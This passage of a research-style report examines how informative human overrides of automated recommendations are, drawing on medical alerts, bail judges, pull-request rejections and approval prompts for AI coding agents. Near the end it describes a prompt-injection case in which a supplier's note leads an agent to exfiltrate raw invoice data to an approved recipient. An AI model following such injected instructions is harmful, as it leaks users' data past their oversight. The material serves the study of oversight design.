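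The patient's history made a much larger difference. Clinicians accepted 40% of the warnings if the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and the study's counts imply that they accepted 96% if the patient had not. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found the same tendency for drug-interaction alerts, where the odds of acceptance were 0.03 times as high if the patient had used the drug before. A doctor has a reason to override a warning about a drug that the patient has taken for years without trouble, but has probably also overridden a similar warning for that patient before. Overrides from opinion and from habit therefore look the same in the log, which makes it difficult to test for habit alone.

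### The habit explanation and its test

*Alert override as a habitual behavior* proposes that overriding alerts becomes a habit. Wang and colleagues list three features that usually produce one: a stable setting, frequent repetition and a satisfying result. Dismissing alerts has all three, the satisfying result being that the alert disappears and the doctor can carry on.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on the Singapore catheter alert. The hospital introduced it in March 2017 with a design of its own, so no physician had seen it before, and the log covers every response from the first day. Over 20 months, 1,152 physicians received 66,049 of these alerts about 1,874 patients. They dismissed 91.2% of all alerts, with 72.5% of all alerts dismissed in under three seconds and about 13% in under one second. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds on a physician's first alert to 2.4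 seconds on the 60th.

#### A formula for habit strength

To measure habit, Wang and colleagues gave each physician a score, H, which changes after every alert:

H(t+1) = H(t) + α × (a(t) − H(t))

a(t) is 1 if the physician dismissed alert number t and 0 if they answered it. The learning rate α determines how far one response moves the score. Every physician starts at H = 0 because none had seen the alert before.

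With the learning rate α at 0.1, a first dismissal raises H from 0 to 0.1. A second adds a tenth of the remaining 0.9, giving 0.19, and a third gives 0.271. Starting from 0, n dismissals in a row bring H to 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If the physician answers an alert properly after the third dismissal, H loses a tenth of its value and drops to 0.244. The table shows the effect of the three learning rates that Wang and colleagues tried.

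| Dismissals in a row | H with α = 0.01 | H with α = 0.05 | H with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues then used H to predict the next response, comparing each physician with the same physician at other times. When H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissal were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. The odds of a dismissal within one second were 36% to 51% higher. This link between H and dismissal appeared at every rank from intern to specialist. They conclude that the habit reinforces itself, because each dismissal raises H and a higher H makes the next dismissal more likely.

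#### Habit or settled opinion

H is a running average of past dismissals, weighted toward recent ones, and doesn't capture what the physician was thinking. Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with a plain past dismissal rate. A physician who considers every alert carefully and rightly postpones nine out of ten will have an H near 0.9, and so will one who postpones nine out of ten without reading them.

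Comparing physicians with themselves removes the effect of a generally dismissive temperament, but not the effect of opinions about particular patients. Suppose a physician has one patient who needs a catheter for weeks and another who is about to have one removed. The physician answers the alert for the second patient but repeatedly dismisses alerts for the first, so H climbs and correctly predicts more dismissals. The physician's past responses would predict the next one even if every response were deliberate. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, length of stay and number of diagnoses, but these only partly capture whether someone still needs a catheter.

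Such runs are more likely because the alert kept reappearing until the physician answered it. A physician who opens a record ten times to check blood results and deals with the catheter on the eleventh leaves ten dismissals and one answer. That is a dismissal rate of 91%, almost exactly the rate in the study, even though the physician dealt with the catheter. Physicians answered about 5,800 alerts, or three per patient on average. The hospital may therefore have got a decision about most of its catheters even though physicians dismissed almost all the alerts.

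Response times are also inconclusive. A physician who has seen the alert 59 times knows what it says and has no reason to reread it. The average response time for the 60th alert also includes only physicians who received at least 60, and they may have been quicker from the start. Some of the junior doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed knew which alert was coming before it appeared, and one remembered only a label and clicking "cancel".

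The best evidence for habit is the 13% of alerts that physicians dismissed within one second. That is long enough to recognise a familiar box but hardly long enough to consider whether this patient still needs a catheter, unless the physician had just been thinking about it. For the 78% of alerts that physicians dismissed more slowly, habit and settled opinion fit the log about equally well. Even if only the 13% were dismissed by reflex, that would cut the attentive reviewer's likelihood ratio from 16 to about 5.

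A better test would use only the first alert for each new patient. A physician's opinion about one patient's catheter gives no reason to dismiss an alert about the next patient, but a habit of dismissing alerts would carry over. Wang and colleagues say that their study can't establish habit as the cause, and that other kinds of alert may have tired the physicians too.

#### How fast a habit should form

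The formula also implies a timetable, and the Seoul records allow a rough check of it. Cha and colleagues followed 993 doctors for the first 18 months of a new record system. The override rate began to climb after month 12, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rate rose more for doctors who received more alerts, and more for trainees than for senior staff.

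The median doctor there received 37.5 alerts a week. Even at the slowest learning rate, 0.01, H gets 90% of the way to its final level within about 230 alerts, or six weeks. A habit of the kind Wang and colleagues describe should therefore have fully formed well before the end of the first year. Cha and colleagues suggest that a year of use may have brought familiarity and fatigue, but the number of alerts rose at about the same time as the override rate. More alerts, or worse ones, could explain the late rise in overrides even if the doctors had not changed.

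Senior doctors have had the most time to form a habit of dismissing alerts, but studies don't consistently find that they dismiss more of them. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study led by Baysari in which senior doctors read 17% of their alerts and junior doctors read 78%. Two other studies found that seniority made no difference. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that in a large emergency department, residents, who are still in training, overrode 64% of alerts and senior faculty overrode 56%.

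### Load by the hour and by the patient

*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence than yearly totals on whether doctors reject more alerts when the day gets difficult, because its model includes the hour. Its main question was whether clinicians respond differently to alerts depending on the patient's race and sex. It used 2.85 million alerts that 512 primary care clinicians in New York received in 2018–19 and 2021–22. The clinicians acted on 14.65% of them. Between 8 in the morning and 6 in the evening, the chance that they acted on an alert was 2.8% lower with each later hour. If the effect is the same every hour, clinicians are about 23% less likely to act on an alert at 5 in the afternoon than on one at 8 in the morning.

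The model by Viswanadham and colleagues compares the same alert at different hours and adjusts for the type of visit, the patient's illnesses and the number of alerts shown, so it is better evidence on load than a yearly total. They suggest a congested schedule or alert overload as the cause. But time of day is only an indirect measure of workload. By the afternoon, a clinician may be running late or tired, or may put off a routine screening because the laboratory is about to close. The model also does not show whether clinicians became worse at telling useful alerts from useless ones or just acted on fewer of both.

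The chance of action was also 22% lower in the later of the two years. About three-quarters of all the alerts came from that year, roughly three times as many as in the earlier one. The lower chance of action is consistent with overload and desensitization, but the pandemic had changed both the work and the patients between the two years.

Doctors in the emergency department overrode 57% of alerts for patients in the most severe category and 69% for those in the least severe, and the difference remained after adjustment for other factors. This is the opposite of what we would expect if difficult patients overloaded doctors. The doctors were evidently paying more attention when a mistake could do more harm. Some junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that they read alerts about unstable patients more carefully, but others said they felt more fatigue because such patients set off so many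 alerts.

The same doctors described fatigue that came in waves, during ward rounds, on after-hours shifts and late at night. It also rose at the start of a shift, because they didn't yet know enough about the patients to respond to the alerts. An analyst could therefore see similar clusters of quick dismissals at the start and end of a shift, even though tiredness would not explain the first.

Some of the junior doctors' overrides followed their colleagues' decisions or habits. One participant said that when a senior colleague had told them to prescribe a drug, they just did it. Others had watched colleagues complain about alerts and click them away, and learned to treat alerts the same way. A new doctor can therefore be inclined to dismiss alerts from the start, and neither the count of past exposures nor H would detect this.

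### Nurses and monitor alarms

Nurses in intensive care receive far more warnings than prescribers do. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites an average of about 152 alarms per bed per day. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* cites studies in which 85% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classified nurses' responses to alarms. Before the nurses received the manual, 39% of responses were effective, meaning the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. In the rest, nurses silenced, ignored or switched off the alarm without investigating, or responded late. About 60% of the alarms sounded during morning shifts, when nurses also had most of the procedures, doctors'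 rounds and visitors. Because alarms and other work both peaked in the morning, either could explain a difference between morning and night responses.

Many of the other studies rely on nurses' own reports of fatigue, which don't consistently rise with exposure. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital in 2024. Those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. In *Exploring the factors influencing alarm fatigue in intensive care units nurses*, nurses with one to four night shifts a month reported more fatigue than nurses with more than four. One explanation it offers is that nurses who often work nights grow numb to the sound. If so, the nurses who respond least to alarms could report the least fatigue and appear the most alert in a survey.

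*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* found that nurses with more alert fatigue and a higher mental load were more inclined to override an AI system's advice. It measured nurses' stated intentions, which may differ from what they do on a ward.

Nurses with heavy workloads may also choose which alarms to neglect. Nurses interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* said that when they have too many tasks and too few staff, they respond first to alarms from emergency patients. If a nurse ignores a stable patient's alarm on such a shift, the reason may be only that another patient needed more urgent care.

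## Whether the rejections were right: expert review and outcomes

Hospital logs show how often and how quickly doctors override alerts, but not whether the overrides were right. To find that out, somebody has to reread the patient's chart or follow what happened afterwards. Researchers have checked decisions by doctors, people who run software projects, judges and retail buyers. Most of the medical and software studies examined only the rejections, which isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

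### Expert review of medical overrides

In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) repeated their group's earlier outpatient study in a hospital. In the outpatient study, prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%. Reviewers then checked the patients' charts for 600 of the overrides, using criteria they had written for each type of alert, and judged an average of 53% appropriate, which matches the override rate only by coincidence.

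An appropriate override rejects a bad proposal. If the 600 reviewed overrides were representative, prescribers rejected about 43,900 bad alerts and 39,000 good ones. Nobody reviewed the 74,594 alerts they accepted. If all of those were good, prescribers caught every bad alert and rejected 39,000 of about 113,600 good ones, or 34%, so the likelihood ratio of an override was 1 ÷ 0.34, or about 2.9. This is the highest ratio possible under any assumption about the accepted alerts. If a fifth of the accepted alerts were bad, the ratio drops to 1.9, and if they were bad as often as the overridden ones, it drops to 1.

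The same upper limit follows for any study that reports the share of alerts overridden, r, and the share of those overrides that reviewers found appropriate, a:

highest possible likelihood ratio = (1 − r × a) ÷ (r × (1 − a))

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient, all types | 53% | 53% | 2.9 |
| Outpatient, patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 4.6 |
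| Outpatient, kidney function | 78% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Inpatient | 73% | about 60% | 1.9 |

Outpatient prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. An analyst who had only the override rates would have judged the two alerts equally poor and perhaps switched both off.

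The inpatient study, which covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, found an even wider spread. Reviewers judged 98% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26% for alerts about the patient's age and 2% for alerts about kidney function. An overridden kidney alert there was almost certainly right. The limit of 1.9 for the hospital as a whole is rough, because the 73% override rate covers only allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The allergy result seems solid, since Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) examined more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system and also report that reviewers found over 96% of overrides appropriate.

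#### Reviewing the accepted alerts too

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed both overridden and accepted alerts, so their data give a likelihood ratio and not just a limit on it. The alerts came from the emergency department of the Seoul hospital where Cha and colleagues had found a 62% override rate. From 20 alerts that doctors there often overrode, Park's team drew 200 cases logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse then judged whether each alert was appropriate for the patient.

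Of the 200 alerts with a logged override, 186 were bad and 14 were not, so the odds that an alert was bad were 13.3 to 1. Of the 182 with a logged acceptance, 168 were bad and 14 were not, which gives odds of 12 to 1. The odds before either answer must lie between those two numbers. The likelihood ratio of a logged override was therefore at most 13.3 ÷ 12, or 1.1, which means that an override in this log gave almost no information about whether the alert was bad.

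The charts, however, showed that after many "accepted" alerts, doctors had withdrawn the order and then entered the same one again within 48 hours. Once Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, doctors had overridden 355 of the 382 alerts. They had followed 13 of the 28 good alerts and 8 of the 354 bad ones, with 6 cases undecided. That makes the catch rate at least 96% and the false-rejection rate 54%, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The doctors' final actions were somewhat informative, but the log recorded only their first responses.

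The ratio of 1.8 is imprecise because it rests on only 28 good alerts. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant (a kappa of 0.47) and less on whether the doctor had responded well (0.28). Random disagreement like this pulls the ratio towards 1, so the doctors may have done better than the measured 1.8. Park and colleagues picked alerts that doctors often override, so the alerts they studied were probably worse than the hospital's average.

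### What "inaccurate warning" meant

A doctor's stated reason for overriding an alert might help separate bad alerts from careless overrides without anyone rereading charts. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) tested this in six intensive care units of an American teaching hospital. Prescribers could override an alert without explanation or choose one of up to six reasons, including "Inaccurate warning". They chose that reason for 268 of 26,501 overrides, or 1%.

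Two reviewers checked the 93 of these rejections that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions, and judged 61 (66%) appropriate. They agreed with the rejection for 40 of the 48 allergy alerts and 21 of the 30 dose alerts, but for none of the 15 interaction alerts.

The zero partly reflects the reviewers' criteria. They counted overriding a drug interaction warning as inappropriate if the combination could harm the patient, however rarely. A doctor in intensive care may consider the same warning wrong because staff are already monitoring the patient's heart rhythm.

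Prescribers seem to have chosen the label deliberately. Only 22 of 493 used it, and the most frequent user, a resident, gave it for only 39% of their overrides. Even so, the label was wrong a third of the time. Reviewers of a broader sample of 2,448 overrides, apparently from the same units and partly the same months, judged 82% appropriate. The two samples contained different mixes of alerts, so the comparison doesn't show that labeled overrides were worse than others, but there is no sign that they were better.

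The label's rarity is a bigger problem for using it as data. If about 80% of the 26,501 overrides were appropriate, the unit's alerts were bad some 21,000 times, and prescribers marked at most 268 of those. An unmarked override therefore isn't evidence that the alert was accurate. A count of the labels would mostly reflect the habits of 22 people. But a hospital can sensibly use the marked overrides as a list of alerts to inspect, since they led the reviewers to real faults, such as a seafood allergy warning on an order for a heart drug.

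Correct labels also led to few fixes. Prescribers corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries behind the marked alerts during the patient's stay, so the other 47 presumably kept triggering the same warning.

### Rejected pull requests

Coding agents submit much of their work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or close. A closed pull request seems like a more considered rejection than a denied command, because the maintainers may have had days to read it. Three studies from 2026 tested this by reviewing closed pull requests individually. All three used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that agents opened on the code-sharing site GitHub between January and August 2025, so they describe agents that developers have since replaced with much better ones.

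In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejections. They attributed 35.7% to agent failure, meaning that tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had workflow causes, for example because someone had already made the same change or the pull request was only a test. They found no reason for the remaining 33.1%.

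Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected proposals for *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, but 38 had disappeared from the site. For *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) sampled 109 rejected proposals from each of five agents and another 109 from human developers for comparison. The two papers' results look hard to reconcile.

| Study | Rejected agent pull requests | Rejected for faulty code | No visible reason or no review |
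|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | 33% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 22% | 38% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 1% | 69% |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the review discussion, so they could not explain closures without comments. Their 1% covers only pull requests that a reviewer said would introduce bugs or break compatibility. The other two teams also counted failed automated checks, which account for 99 of the 133 code failures that Ehsani and colleagues found. Peralta and colleagues removed every pull request without a human comment before sampling, which would have excluded many of the silent closures.

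Rejections without a stated reason make any estimate of the agents' failures uncertain. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, the share of rejections that were the agent's fault is between 36%, if none of the unexplained ones were, and 69%, if all of them were. The range is 48% to 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 24% to 55% for Devin, another coding agent. Because these ranges overlap, we can't be sure that a rejection is stronger evidence of a fault in one agent's work than in the other's. The unexplained cases may not resemble the explained ones, since a maintainer has less reason to comment when the fault is obvious or when nobody read the code.

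Some of these rejections didn't come from a reviewer. Devin can close its own pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounts for 32% of the rejections of its pull requests in the sample that Nakashima and colleagues coded. In other cases, the developer who ran the agent only wanted to see what it would do, then closed the pull request. Pull requests that maintainers ignore also tend to be closed eventually, so unexamined proposals are counted among the rejections, as they are with medical alerts.

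Rejected human pull requests often lack an explanation too, so the problem isn't specific to AI or to tired reviewers of AI code. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 62% of them. They suggest that analysts first filter out pull requests that the author closed within seven days, or those that somebody closed within 45 days without ever commenting. Both rules are crude. On the hand-coded sample, the first scored 69% on a combined measure of precision and recall, and the second had an average precision of 73%.

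Maintainers can also be right to reject sound code. Closing a duplicate is correct, for example, because the project doesn't need the same change twice. The 36% is therefore a lower limit on the agents' failures, and the share of rejections that were right would be higher. A company that trained an agent to write different code whenever a maintainer closed a duplicate would be teaching it to avoid code that had nothing wrong with it.

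None of the three studies checked whether the merged pull requests deserved merging. Peralta and colleagues examined how 364 of them were merged. In 79% of those, no visible feedback was followed by revisions, and no reviewer made changes. Excellent code and inattentive maintainers would explain this equally well.

### The outcome nobody sees

Reviewers' verdicts depend on their criteria, so patient outcomes are a useful check. In the sample of 2,448 overrides from intensive care, separate reviewers who did not know the verdicts looked for injuries from the drugs that doctors had prescribed despite an alert. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 overrides judged inappropriate and 2.7 per 100 judged appropriate. The difference is good support for the verdicts, although the reviewers considered nearly all the injuries only possibly caused by the drug.

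Harm is rare enough that small samples can easily miss it. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no injuries in 43 cases where doctors had overridden a warning against a drug combination. The true injury rate could still be as high as 7%.

Outcomes like these exist only because the doctor overrode the alert and the patient took the drug. With a coding agent, outcomes exist only for commands the developer approves, because a denied command never runs. Outcomes can therefore show that a doctor was wrong to reject an alert or that a developer was wrong to approve a command, but they mostly can't show the opposite mistakes.

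An outcome test judges overrides by comparing their results with what would have happened if the person had followed the system. Bail decisions show why this is difficult. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the trial, often with an algorithm's recommendation. If the judge releases someone despite a recommendation to detain, records will show whether that person came to court or was arrested again, but if the judge detains someone despite a recommendation to release, there is no way to observe what that person would have done if released.

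### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem for 62 judges in a large American city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for those who scored 6, about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

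A judge may override the algorithm simply because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. That is a difference in criterion and not in the ability to tell risky defendants from safe ones. To isolate ability, Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm the same release rate as the judge:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

M is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or are arrested again, which the study calls misconduct. ΔM is the judge's M minus the M of an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 85%, the algorithm releases the 85% with the lowest scores. ΔM is zero for a judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but sets a different threshold, and a positive ΔM means the judge ranks defendants less accurately than the algorithm.

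The second term includes people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained, so we can't calculate it from the records alone. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all, some or none of the detained defendants would have offended if released.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's rota. Cases go to whichever judge is on shift, so judges who work the same shifts see similar defendants, assigned nearly at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so their records show the misconduct rate for nearly the whole group. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for each score threshold to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at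 any judge's release rate.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The comparison with chance follows from two misconduct rates. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If judges had released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, so the detained defendants must have been less risky than the released ones. Judges released 83% of defendants, so these rates imply that about 9% of the rest would have committed misconduct if released, although a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change that figure a great deal.

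Most judges did worse than the algorithm even when Angelova and colleagues allowed for other aims that judges might have had. A judge who cares mainly about violent crime could look unskilled on a measure that counts missed court dates, but 91% of judges still did worse when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The researchers also grouped defendants by race, age, education and charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. The law in that city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge with additional aims would be going beyond what the law allows.

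Results differ between courts. In a randomised trial of a different pretrial risk score, the score did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. So the value of a judge's override depends on how good the algorithm is as well as on the judge.

### Other overrides with visible results

A software fault at a child-welfare hotline gave researchers something close to seeded errors in real work. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and the fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff moved closer to the algorithm's assessments after the tool was introduced, but were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. The staff's rejections therefore carried some information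 about whether the score was correct, even though nobody had told them of the fault.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which studied the same tool, points out that these workers had experience reading the raw data behind a case. It raises the possibility that a neat summary would have led them to trust it and stop checking the data. If so, they could have caught fewer wrong scores. A developer who sees only an agent's description of a command is arguably in the position of a worker relying on such a summary.

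Firms can run experiments that courts can't, such as letting an algorithm decide for some products and a manager for others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) reports such an experiment at a car parts retailer, whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides significantly reduced profit overall. The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, but better on products whose sales were still growing.

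A likely explanation is that the tool has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may know something about it that isn't in the data. Merchants have less to add about products with a long sales history. At this retailer, an override was good evidence against the tool's decision when the product was new, but evidence of the merchant's own error when it was established. Reviewers found a similar difference between allergy and kidney alerts.

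Outcomes can mislead when the override itself changes them. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parole officers who could depart from the supervision level that a risk score recommended. Reoffending consistently fell when officers chose a stricter level, but stricter supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone. Showing that the officers had picked the right people would also require evidence that stricter supervision helped those parolees more than it would have helped others with the same score.

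### Differences between people, and the missing caseload

Angelova and colleagues estimate that the best 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The gap between good and poor judges was not just luck. Judges whose misconduct rate was one point higher than the algorithm's in the first half of their cases had a rate about 0.7 points higher than the algorithm's in the second half.

High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so the override rate did not distinguish them. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people without a telephone number or with an address in another state, neither of which predicts misconduct particularly well. In a survey, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance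 abuse and money, and low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing about someone who had committed a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. An auditor reviewing those detentions one by one would find no explanation in the defendants' files, because the cause was the previous case.

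A high override rate may be a warning sign in hiring, though it was no guide among the judges. Angelova and colleagues cite earlier research in which managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse hires. An organisation that wants to know whose rejections to trust therefore has to check some of them against outcomes or expert review.

Providers who override alerts often aren't necessarily careless either. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* selected the 62 primary care providers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often and reviewed eight overrides from each. About 68% of these overrides were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. Eight cases per provider are too few to tell which providers were careless.

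None of this settles whether workload makes rejections worse. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' skill was related to experience, sex, race, politics, legal training or past police work. They found a clear relationship only for police work, with former officers less likely to be among the skilled judges. They did not test caseload, and their method would hide much of its effect because it adjusts for the shift, which removes the difference between a crowded night and a quiet morning. The court would be a promising place to study workload because it runs around the clock and judges usually decide from a written report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes.

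The closest proxy for load is the number of alerts prescribers received about drugs that can harm the kidneys. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for the others. Reviewers judged only 29% of 289 overrides appropriate, and a slightly smaller share among the frequent overriders. If 29% applied to both groups, the likelihood ratio of an override would be at most 1.6 for prescribers with few alerts and 1.15 for those with many.

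Both overload and habit would produce this result. But the count is a total, not an hourly rate, so it measures exposure at least as much as load. Prescribers with many kidney alerts probably also treat more patients with kidney disease, and may have formed firm opinions about dosing that the reviewers didn't share.

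## Experiments with approval prompts for AI agents

Most experiments on how people answer an AI agent's approval prompts date from 2026, whereas hospitals have logged rejected alerts for decades. In three of the experiments, the researchers wrote the bad proposals themselves, so they could measure catch rates. Two also provide false-rejection rates, and therefore likelihood ratios. The third, Anthropic's, has no false-rejection rate, but it is by far the largest and the only one with sessions long enough to show how people answer after dozens of prompts.

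### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

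Testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Each tester contributed only one answer, so the sampling error is two percentage points either way. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If the commands were so obviously dangerous that anyone who read them would refuse, the catch rate equals the share of prompts that testers read. Testers would then have read about one prompt in six early on and one in twenty later, which puts h in the mixture model at 83% and then 95%. But some testers may have read the command and approved it anyway, because they didn't recognise the danger or because a test environment contains nothing worth protecting. A developer with unsaved work on the machine has more reason to refuse. People who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual, so the 13.6% could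 be too low or too high for ordinary work.

The drop from 17% to 5% is good evidence that people catch less after many prompts, but it compares different people. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so Anthropic couldn't compare the same person's early and late responses to one. The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who answered fastest or whose tasks needed more commands, and they had probably been working longer. Habit, tiredness and growing trust in the agent would all produce the same decline. Anthropic also didn't vary the difficulty of the work or the number of prompts per hour, so the result is about repetition and time rather than workload.

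Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, in which an automated check would replace most prompts by default. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Because the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, a person would have been a weaker backup for the check than the testers' overall rejection rate of 13.6% suggests. This overlap may depend on which commands Anthropic chose, since other commands might be easy for people to recognise as dangerous but hard for a classifier.

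#### Borrowing a false-rejection rate

Anthropic gives no false-rejection rate for the testers, so we can't tell how informative their rejections were. As an illustration, if they rejected 3% of good commands, the rate at which Claude Code users reject permission prompts in everyday work, the likelihood ratio of a rejection would be 13.6 ÷ 3, or about 4.5, over the whole study. After 50 or more prompts, it would be 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7.

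These ratios are rough estimates. The 3% comes from other people working on their own projects, and it includes rejections of bad commands as well as good ones. The ratio of 1.7 also assumes that testers rejected good commands as often after 50 prompts as at the start. If they were approving more and more prompts without reading them, the false-rejection rate would have fallen in proportion to the catch rate, for example from 3% to about 0.9%, and the likelihood ratio would have stayed at 5.7. With a late catch rate of 5%, rejections could therefore carry very little information or as much as they did at the start. If the vendor recorded the testers' answers to their ordinary prompts, that data would mostly settle the question.

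### More information and a similar likelihood ratio

An approval prompt shows the agent's next action, but the reason to refuse it may come from several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so someone who sees only this request has little reason to refuse.

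Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when the prompt includes the missing history. They had 80 volunteers answer 12 requests each, for a total of 960 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Twenty volunteers used each of four interfaces:

- **Short description:** a conventional prompt that briefly describes the action.
- **Exact action:** the description plus the details of the command, such as the file and the recipient.
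- **Full log:** all of that plus the user's original instructions and a list of the agent's steps in order.
- **Linked summary:** the same facts as the full log, but with the relevant steps highlighted and their combined effect stated in one sentence.

Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when shown the short description and 24.2% when shown the linked summary. The table shows the corresponding catch rates and the likelihood ratios calculated from the published counts.

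| Interface | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Likelihood ratio of a rejection | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 5.40 | 0.60 | 16 s |
| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 5.67 | 0.48 | 23 s |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 5.40 | 0.37 | 39 s |
| Linked summary | 75.8% | 14.2% | 5.35 | 0.28 | 33 s |

Better information raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points but barely changed the share of rejected requests that were unsafe, which was about 84% with every interface. The share of approved requests that were unsafe fell from 38% with the short description to 22% with the linked summary.

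The ratio stayed the same because volunteers with more information also rejected more of the good requests. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so they were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, but they were also more willing to reject, which lowers the ratio. The two changes cancelled out. The mixture model would produce the same pattern if volunteers with more information approved fewer requests unread. The longer decision times fit that explanation, but the short description also left out facts that even a careful reader would have needed.

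The close match between the four ratios is partly luck. Volunteers rejected only 10 good requests with the short description and 17 with the linked summary. Even if all the decisions were independent, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 3 to 10 for the short description and from 3.4 to 8.4 for the linked summary. The results rule out a large change in how informative a rejection is, such as a tenfold increase, but not a modest one.

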